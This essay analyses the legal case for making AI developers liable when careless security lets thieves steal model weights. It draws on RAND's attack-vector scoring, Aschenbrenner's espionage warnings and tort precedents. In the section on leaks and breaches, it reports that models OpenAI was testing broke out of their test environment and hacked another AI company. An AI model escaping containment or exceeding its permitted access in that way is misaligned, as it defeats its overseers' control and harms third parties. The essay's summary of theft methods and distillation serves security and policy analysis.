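# The case for a legal duty to secure AI model weights, from RAND's 2024 report and "Situational Awareness"

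## The argument in outline and the legal terms it needs

In American law and policy, proponents of a legal duty to secure AI model weights argue that the companies building the most advanced models should face legal consequences if they guard them carelessly and a thief uses a stolen copy to hurt people. Much of the factual material comes from two works. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes how attackers could steal a model and what it would take to stop them. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) warned that AI companies were leaving their most valuable secrets open to foreign spies. The legal reasoning comes mostly from scholars of tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them.

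### Weights, copies and open release

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside the function after training has adjusted them, and they are stored as a file. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its file is terabytes in size.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data gathering and research behind it, and needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief might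 be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy on their own machines avoids these controls. The model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone who has the weights can train it further to refuse less.

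Some developers publish their weights, often calling this open-sourcing. RAND's report excludes published models, since guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. It does advise developers to consider, before publishing, whether a model's risks justify keeping control of it. Open release complicates the argument for a duty to secure weights, because it is unclear why a company that may give its weights to everyone should be liable for losing them to one thief. Choi (2026) offers an answer in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, arguing that developers who release models openly should still have to take due care, because tort law long ago discredited the idea that charitable actors may cause harm with impunity. On that view, the same obligation covers both publishing a model and guarding it. A company that kept a model private because it thought release too dangerous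 would also struggle to argue, after a leak, that nobody could have foreseen harm.

### The two works

Sella Nevo and four RAND colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, following an interim report in 2023. They drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The report is meant to help security teams at AI companies check their plans and to give policymakers a shared vocabulary for questioning those companies. It grades attackers by capability, lists 38 ways they could reach the weights and describes five levels of protection. RAND calls its benchmarks for those levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and adds that the levels do not by themselves determine how much security anyone needs. RAND covers liability separately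 in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, before he posted his 165-page essay series online in June 2024. He wrote for general readers who, in his view, had barely noticed what was coming. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, would arrive by 2027, and he forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. One chapter of the series covers security.

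Aschenbrenner's evidence differs in kind from RAND's. He relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and what he called "SF-gossip", and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), cautioned that he leaned on "lots of speculation and projection". He also had a commercial interest in the subject, having already founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Fortune (2025) later covered his rise as a hedge-fund manager. He claimed no expertise in stopping a state's intelligence services. He wrote that he had no security clearance and could not give a proper account of what was needed, and he recommended RAND's report as the best public source. A court or legislature should therefore be slow to treat the two works' agreement about protective measures as independent confirmation.

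### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

Negligence is the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, state judges have developed most negligence law case by case, so outcomes can differ between states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an injured person must normally prove four things: a duty, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage of a kind the law recognises.

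*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a hypothetical case that shows how these would apply to stolen weights. A developer protects a stored model poorly against insiders, and one of them copies the weights and uses a dangerous capability of the model to kill many people. If the insider was an employee and a victim's family sues the developer, the family cannot simply hold it liable for the employee's crime, because employers ordinarily are not liable for wrongs that employees commit outside the scope of their work. The family's claim has to rest on the developer's own carelessness.

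The argument would begin with the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies it to how developers store models as well as how they build and release them. With stolen weights, however, a criminal directly causes the harm, and courts sometimes decline, for reasons of policy or fairness, to hold one party liable for enabling another's crime. Ramakrishnan expects the duty to still apply in a case like this.

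Breach means failing to use reasonable care, which is the care a careful firm would take in the same position. The theft alone does not prove breach, because a determined thief can steal from a careful company. The family would have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. For example, the developer might have let hundreds of employees copy the raw weights and kept no record of who did. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes treat the violation of a protective statute as conclusive evidence.

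Causation has two parts. First, the family must show that the deaths would not have happened but for the breach. They cannot show this if the insider needed full access for his job and no reasonable control would have stopped him, because the missing log then made no difference. They also cannot show it if he could have done the same thing with a model that anyone can download. Second, the connection must be direct enough for a court to hold the developer responsible, which usually depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a careful person would have anticipated this kind of harm. A later act such as the insider's crime can count as an intervening cause and relieve the developer of liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to treat misuse by others this way only when the defendant could not have foreseen it.

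Damage is easy to show when people have died, but harder to show for other consequences of theft. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, and outsiders have no claim if the theft injures nobody. This limits how lawyers can use Aschenbrenner's argument, because the harm he feared most was that China would steal the weights and erase America's lead in AI, and no individual plaintiff could easily sue over that loss.

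Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care, so breach is no longer in question. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. The owner and the blaster must compensate the people they injure because the law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI in much the same way. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School also favours strict liability for advanced AI, as a modest measure for a time when models "occasionally end up hacking infrastructure and scamming ordinary people". The victim's family would then not need to find the missing log, but they would still have to prove causation. Storing model weights could be compared to storing explosives in a populated area, a traditional example of an abnormally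 dangerous activity, but courts rarely add to the list.

Products liability, a set of rules for defective goods that sometimes impose strict liability, fits less well. It applies to sellers and distributors, and in Ramakrishnan's example the developer has sold nothing.

Unlike a duty to secure weights, strict liability also lets the developer decide how much to spend on security, as long as it pays for any harm that results. A court applying negligence judges the security itself.

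Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets rules for developers in advance, officials check whether developers follow them, and a company can face a penalty before any theft occurs. Lawmakers could go further and require companies to obtain a licence before they develop the riskiest models. In the running example, an inspector might have noticed that the log was missing before the insider stole the weights.

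Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, and a ruling may come years after the injury. They value tort law chiefly because it already applies, whereas the United States had almost no regulation of frontier AI when they wrote. Ramakrishnan still called that regulation "anemic" in 2026, although California and New York had by then passed laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Regulation also affects tort cases, because breaking a rule helps to prove negligence, but obeying it does not usually guarantee a defence.

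### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for a legal duty runs as follows.

1. Theft of model weights is foreseeable.
2. Stolen weights can seriously harm people outside the company.
3. The law already obliges those who hold dangerous things to guard them against thieves.
4. Effective precautions are known and affordable.
5. Developers will not take enough of these precautions unprompted.

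Therefore the law should require developers to take them.

Neither a court nor a legislature would need all five premises. A family suing for negligence need not prove that companies in general neglect security (premise 5), because the court is judging one company's conduct. A legislature does not need an existing obligation to guard dangerous things (premise 3), because it can create a new one. But it does need premise 5, because if developers already protected their weights well enough, a statute would add costs but little safety.

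Both works support the claim that theft is foreseeable. RAND gives evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of its listed methods, and Aschenbrenner names states with the motive and the means. Neither makes a legal finding, and a court would still have to decide whether a careful developer would have expected the particular theft.

The two sources support the claim of serious harm more conditionally. RAND concludes that someone who holds the weights faces few barriers to misusing them, but it calls the assessment of large-scale risk from models "a nascent field". Aschenbrenner conceded that a theft of GPT-4 would not matter much and placed the danger a few years ahead. That danger is now closer. In April 2026, as Ramakrishnan reports, Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and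 web browser. A thief could do damage with that model before AGI exists.

RAND describes many precautions that companies can take now, but judges its highest level of protection currently out of reach. Aschenbrenner similarly thought AI companies could easily make some improvements, which he called "low-hanging fruit," and match the secrecy of trading firms, but would need government help to withstand a state's full effort.

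"Situational Awareness" gives the clearest reason to think that developers will do too little on their own. A security measure that slows one company's research by 10% may make it fall behind its rivals, even when the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. RAND is more restrained, but it also expects that adequate security for rapidly improving models will take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

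Neither work supplies the legal premise that those who hold dangerous things must guard them against thieves, and neither concludes that AI companies have a legal duty to secure their weights. RAND wanted its security levels to inform security teams' decisions and left open whether policymakers should act through regulation or voluntary commitments. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help protect the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that falls on companies alone. If he is right that no private firm can keep out a determined state, a court could hardly find a firm negligent for failing to do so, but it could still find negligence if the firm let an employee walk out with the weights.

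## What the two works showed about the risk of theft

A court or legislature relying on the two works would need them to support the claims that theft of weights is foreseeable and that stolen weights can seriously harm outsiders. RAND gathered much evidence about how thieves could reach the weights, but far less about what thieves would do with them. In "Situational Awareness," Aschenbrenner described both more vividly but with less evidence.

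### How RAND assessed attackers

The 32 experts RAND interviewed (31 according to the report's conclusion) also included six prominent people from the information security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, official documents and news coverage, mainly to find evidence for their statements.

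RAND's report lists attack vectors, which are distinct ways of reaching and copying the weights. A vector qualified if the researchers found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. Without such evidence, it could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. Only a small number of advanced methods that some states use were included because of testimony about secret use, but outsiders cannot check them. Because the evidence could come from an attack on any kind of digital system, a vector's inclusion does not mean that anyone has used it to steal an AI model.

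RAND defined five classes of operational capacity to describe who might use these methods. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
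| OC3 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but existing access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people from various professions, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, pursuing their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion |

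RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. It estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets.

The experts helped RAND score how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND revised the scores over several rounds, including in-person workshops, and described the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

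The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only widely available security, so a well-defended developer should do better. Success means only that the attacker got closer to the weights. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would succeed about 34% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Ten independent tries with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

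### What RAND found

The list has 38 vectors in nine categories. The table gives the highest score that any vector in each category received from three of the five classes.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
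| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in practice, and have succeeded even against organisations that had spent heavily on security. In a breach reported in 2010, intruders ran their own code inside Google's network and gained the ability to alter its source code. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. Attackers also breached Iran's nuclear programme, even though it kept sensitive systems off the internet.

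Criminals and insiders are a serious threat, as well as states. Attackers in OC3, the category that covers them, scored 4 or 5 on 13 of the 38 vectors, including bribery, extortion and deceiving staff into giving up access. Even an amateur had a 40–60% chance of succeeding with three of them: out-of-date software, deception of staff and exposed credentials. A developer that ignored such weaknesses could not plausibly blame a theft on a foreign government's extraordinary powers.

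RAND also counted eight vectors that were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for stronger ones, including an armed break-in and getting a spy hired as an employee. The score table contains nine, because a military takeover also fits the description. "Feasible" here means any score above 1, so a feasible vector could still probably fail. Whether a developer should have expected theft through one of these vectors depends largely on whether it should have expected a state to target it.

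The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. Their estimates varied little for ordinary digital attacks but widely for supply-chain attacks, physical intrusion and human intelligence. Their main point of agreement about AI-specific attacks was that nobody could be sure how feasible these were. They increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The evidence is therefore strongest for theft by an insider, as in the running example.

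RAND warned that its assessments might understate the danger. Most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason for a security team to be cautious, but it is harder for a plaintiff to use because a court cannot examine attacks that remain secret.

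### Aschenbrenner's threat model

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to protect their weights and their algorithmic secrets, meaning the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI. He thought protecting the weights would become critical once models could do AI research. A rival state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, and America's lead would vanish. Both countries might then race ahead without taking time for safety. He also worried that terrorists or smaller hostile states could use a stolen model without its safeguards.

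In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting weights because companies were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that stealing these secrets could be worth as much to China as making its computing cluster at least ten times larger. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some talked about them at parties.

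RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It identifies 44 attack vectors and notes that a company generally cannot isolate an insight in one file as it can weights. Code, documents and employees' memories all contain the insight, and someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. If Aschenbrenner was right about the priorities, a legal duty limited to weights would not address the more urgent problem, the theft of algorithmic insights.

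His best-known forecast on security also concerned these secrets. In June 2024 he wrote that American companies would let crucial AGI breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years. He did not predict that anyone would steal weights by then, and lawyers should not cite the forecast as if he had. The period ended in June 2026 without public confirmation of such a leak, although successful espionage might never come to light. Because the forecast is so hard to check, it is weak evidence of what a careful company should have expected.

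Some of the evidence in "Situational Awareness" is stronger. It listed known cases of state hacking, such as the theft of 22 million US security clearance files and Russian hackers' recent theft of emails from Microsoft executives. It also cited Google DeepMind's own safety framework, which it interpreted as putting the company at level 0 on a security scale that ran to 4. Both works cited the director of the FBI on the scale of Chinese hacking, in RAND's case for an implied workforce of more than 175,000 hackers.

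Readers cannot verify some of the other claims. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal AGI weights even if a private company ran a crash programme to protect them. Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading American AI research every night, but Andreessen introduced this as "my own assumption". Aschenbrenner doubted that the Chinese government yet understood the importance of AGI or was making its most extreme efforts to get it. He expected the full assault he described to come later.

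### The Ding case

Aschenbrenner's main example of theft from a leading AI developer was the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer indicted in March 2024. Aschenbrenner called it "probably just the tip of the iceberg" of Chinese espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The documents contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but no model weights.

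In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria saw no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only evidence suggesting that he had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company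 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The outcome makes the case weaker evidence of state espionage but better evidence of the danger from insiders. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding kept taking files for about a year from a company that Aschenbrenner thought likely had the best security of any AI developer. Aschenbrenner wrote that Ding was caught because of other blunders, such as openly launching startups in China. After this case, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have imagined theft by an employee. The comparison with weights is limited, though, because RAND expected the size of a frontier model's file to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

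### Leaks, breaches and distillation since 2023

RAND's report pointed to "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. The arguable one was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer had leaked it. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders. The leaks show that a company can quickly lose control of copies it hands out, but they provide little evidence about break-ins at a developer that keeps its weights to itself.

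Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and no confirmed case appears to have surfaced in the year since. Other kinds of breaches have occurred, including the intrusion into Microsoft's email. In July 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another AI company. CBS News identified the company as Hugging Face in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

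The lack of a confirmed theft gives only weak support to a developer that calls the risk speculative, because a company may have lost its weights without knowing it, in line with RAND's point about undiscovered intrusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

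Much of what American officials have called theft during 2026 is distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the technique is legitimate and widely used. American developers object when competitors evade their access rules to do it. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

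In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called this the core of the companies' AI development strategy. The agencies believed that the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, saying that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

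RAND's 2024 report listed distillation as an attack vector. It estimated that distillation had a 20–40% chance of success for OC3 and OC4 operations and 40–60% for OC5 operations, but warned that the attack could change very rapidly. If the American agencies are right, commercial companies have since used distillation repeatedly, and RAND's scores may have been too low. The comparison is imperfect because RAND was scoring progress towards obtaining the weights, and distillation produces only an imitation of the model. White House official Michael Kratsios has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

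Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want American capabilities and will make great efforts to get them. But it does little to support a duty to secure weights, because the distillers use a service that the developer offers to customers. A developer could lose capabilities this way even if its weights were perfectly secure.

### A particular theft and the harm after it

By the end of 2024, any frontier developer could have known that people might try to steal its weights and that an insider or criminal group might succeed. Theft was therefore foreseeable in a general sense, but a lawsuit would concern a particular theft, and the evidence of foreseeability is much stronger for some thefts than for others. If an employee copied weights that hundreds of colleagues could also reach, RAND's scores, the experts' concern about insiders and the Ding case would all be directly relevant.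 A developer whose weights were stolen by a state using a secret technique that experts disagreed about could fairly reply that it could not have known what to expect from general warnings about espionage.

Showing that a theft would harm the public requires separate evidence. A thief might use a model for commercial gain, sell it, study it or keep it secret, and none of these would necessarily injure anyone. RAND's report showed that anyone holding the weights could misuse them, but not that a typical thief would. Aschenbrenner's worst scenario depended on models that did not exist when he wrote "Situational Awareness".

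Developers have since provided better evidence of foreseeable harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that during 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings of dangerous capabilities, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show such capabilities. They added safeguards as a precaution. Developers' safety frameworks cover dangers such as helping novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is much weaker than expecting it, but a company that had written this about its own model could hardly call the harm unimaginable after the model was stolen.

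However, the same report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models anyone can download. A thief who steals a frontier model may therefore gain only several months' head start before comparable models are free to download, and the theft would add most to the danger during those months.

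## Whether foreseeable theft creates a duty of care

A developer that fails to prevent a foreseeable theft is negligent only if it had a legal duty to guard against it. In May 2024, six days before RAND published its report, van der Merwe and colleagues thought it plausible that developers of sufficiently dangerous models should have a duty to protect the weights from theft. They listed this as a topic for future research, among several duties a statute might spell out. They were more definite that a court could be persuaded that serious misuse was foreseeable, partly because many experts were warning of it and many frontier companies acknowledged the possibility.

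Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, argued in 2026 that existing negligence law covers poorly guarded weights. He cites RAND's report on the threats to them and thanks Aschenbrenner, among dozens of others, for suggestions and conversations. The two articles agree, but they share an author and so represent a single line of legal reasoning.

### Why negligence applies and products liability does not

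Products liability does not cover the theft in Ramakrishnan's insider example, because a developer that merely stores a model has not sold or distributed it. The same is true if a foreign spy intercepts weights on their way to a government laboratory for testing. In one such transfer, OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

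Courts have extended products liability before, to leases for example, but only for companies in a commercial chain of distribution. Products liability also focuses a jury on the product's design. A stolen model may work exactly as its developer intended, and the fault lies in how the developer guarded it. In a negligence case, the jury decides how a reasonably careful person would have acted, so it can consider who had access to the weights and whether anyone checked the logs.

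The general duty of care in negligence does not depend on a sale. Courts sometimes make exceptions to it for criminal misuse, but Ramakrishnan writes that they often keep the duty in place when someone steals a dangerous object from the defendant, at least if the resulting harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. He cites one decision on this point, which is about anthrax. The suits over foundation models that he lists mostly concern harm from chatbots, so he argues by analogy.

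### The stolen anthrax case

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, inhaled the spores and died. His widow sued the federal government, which ran an army laboratory that worked with anthrax, and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the spores came from the defendants. According to her complaints, samples had been missing from the army laboratory as early as 1992, and Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of people it hired to work with anthrax. The defendants argued that they owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal.

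In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida answered a question of state law from a federal appeals court. It ruled by four votes to one that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the general public a duty to take reasonable care to stop unauthorised people from obtaining and spreading those materials. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act carefully, and the duty grows with the risk.

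The law seldom requires people to protect strangers from criminals, so the majority also had to explain why this case involved more than a failure to do so. It reasoned that the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, and that poor security was a careless way of doing that work. The opinion quotes a textbook's comparison with a train driver who fails to blow the whistle, an omission that courts treat as careless driving.

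A frontier developer also chooses to create something dangerous, and the public can do little to protect itself once a thief has a copy. The complaint against Battelle, about unmonitored staff and missing background checks, would need few changes to fit an AI company. But the court stressed that anthrax poses a "virtually unparalleled risk", a description that does not fit most models. The family in the insider example would have to show that the stolen model was exceptionally dangerous, perhaps by using the developer's own safety tests. Courts outside Florida could also disagree with the ruling.

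The court assumed in its ruling that the allegations were true and said it could not know whether the widow could prove them. In 2009 the Eleventh Circuit, in *Maureen Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute*, sent the case back to the trial court. The government later settled without admitting fault, as PBS reported in *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*. It did so shortly before the judge was due to dismiss the suit or send it to trial, so no court decided whether the army laboratory's security was unreasonable or had caused the death. Genetic tests had linked the spores to one flask, and as many as 219 people had access to material from it. A plaintiff could use that number to argue that access was too loose, but it would also make it harder to prove who took the spores and which precaution would have prevented the theft.

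### Stolen guns and vehicles

Owners of more ordinary dangerous objects have sometimes escaped liability. In *James Steinle v. United States*, decided in 2021, a federal ranger had left a loaded pistol in a parked car in San Francisco. Someone stole it, and four days later a man who had found it fired it and killed a woman on a pier. The trial judge, in *Steinle, et al v. United States of America, et al*, assumed that a jury could find the ranger negligent. But the judge said that too much time had passed and too many events had intervened, according to KQED, and noted that there was no evidence that the shooter had stolen the gun. The appeals court also ruled against the family, holding under California law that the connection between the ranger's storage of the gun and the death was too remote.

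The same judge had earlier cited California decisions that reached the opposite result. In those cases, Courthouse News' *San Francisco Not Liable for Killing Blamed on Alien* reports, owners had left bulldozers and trucks unlocked overnight with the keys in the ignition, and courts held them liable for the damage and injuries that followed. California's "special circumstances" doctrine is an exception to the usual rule that a driver who leaves the keys in an ordinary car isn't liable for how a thief drives it.

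In *Bridges v. Parrish*, a 2013 case that Ramakrishnan cites, North Carolina's highest court said that someone who possesses a legal but dangerous object is not automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime. A plaintiff could still claim that the owner was careless, but the case gives a developer a useful precedent.

An insider who copies weights and soon uses them to kill is closer to the bulldozer thief than to the man on the pier. But if he sells the weights, the buyer shares them, and a stranger uses a copy to kill two years later, the developer could argue from *Steinle* that its carelessness was too remote from the deaths. This is a serious problem for the case for a duty, because a thief can copy a file endlessly and may well want to sell it.

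### The thief's crime and the courts' exceptions

Even without such a long chain of events, a developer would argue that the thief's crime was an intervening cause. Ramakrishnan cites a rule that answers this from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. If the likelihood of a crime is part of what makes someone's conduct negligent, the crime does not excuse them. A company secures its weights to stop thieves, so it could hardly use the theft to excuse poor security.

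But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Judges may call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Stealing weights and using them to kill are also separate crimes, and evidence that a developer should have foreseen the theft does not prove that it should have foreseen the killing.

Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty on public policy grounds, even if the crime was foreseeable. They have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, and some have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse of their products. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns. They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the potential damages are enormous, which could hurt plaintiffs most after the worst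 thefts.

These exceptions largely protect ordinary commerce. A court that made car dealers investigate their customers would burden many harmless sales. A duty to secure weights interferes less with sales, because a developer can guard them and still sell access to the model. The developer could reply that strict security slows its research, as Aschenbrenner recognised. A judge might weigh that delay when deciding whether a duty exists, but it seems better to weigh it when deciding how much security is reasonable.

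### Proving that the stolen model caused the harm

Suppose criminals use a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital may never learn that the attackers used AI, let alone which developer's model it was. The developer will have no log of what a thief did with a private copy.

A plaintiff who can identify the model must still prove that the attackers could not have carried out the attack without it and that better security would have kept it from them. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury could infer causation if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. In an older case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had last been seen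 more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the crew member.

A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that let hundreds of employees copy its weights. It might let a jury infer that tighter access would have prevented the theft, especially if nobody could be sure because the developer had failed to keep logs. That inference would be little help to victims who had no evidence that a stolen model was involved.

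Ramakrishnan also wants courts to let juries infer negligence from the mere fact that a model malfunctioned badly, for instance by encouraging a child's suicide. This would not help the family here, because a stolen model that obeys the thief has not malfunctioned. They would still need evidence of poor security.

### The incentive not to look for weaknesses

A company that tests its security and writes down every weakness creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. The record could show that managers knew of a danger and ignored it, which may expose the company to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. A developer that fears lawsuits might therefore avoid finding out how easily someone could steal its weights.

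Careful records can also help a defendant show that it took reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan does not think this removes the problem. He considers tort liability "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of care. RAND's report makes wilful ignorance a little harder to defend, since any developer can read its list of attack methods, but it cannot show which of those methods would work against a particular developer.

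### Why losing weights could be wrongful when publishing them is lawful

A lawful act can still be negligent, which partly answers the objection about open release. Driving is lawful, but careless drivers still have to compensate the people they injure. Like Choi, Ramakrishnan thinks a developer can be liable for publishing a model carelessly, unless a court makes a policy exception.

Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study the model and reduces a few large companies' control over the technology. A court could weigh these benefits against the danger and conclude that publication was reasonable. A developer whose weights are stolen cannot point to similar benefits, because the thief has no reason to share the copy with researchers. The two rules are therefore compatible. However, a developer that has already published an equally dangerous model would struggle to explain why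 it guards the next one, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that the theft made a difference.

The objection becomes stronger as open models improve. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. If he is right, someone injured after that could not easily prove that the attackers needed a stolen copy.

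Tort law may encourage companies worried about lawsuits to release their weights, because victims will often find it harder to trace an attack to a downloadable model than to one whose developer logs its use. Under negligence law, though, a company would also have to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

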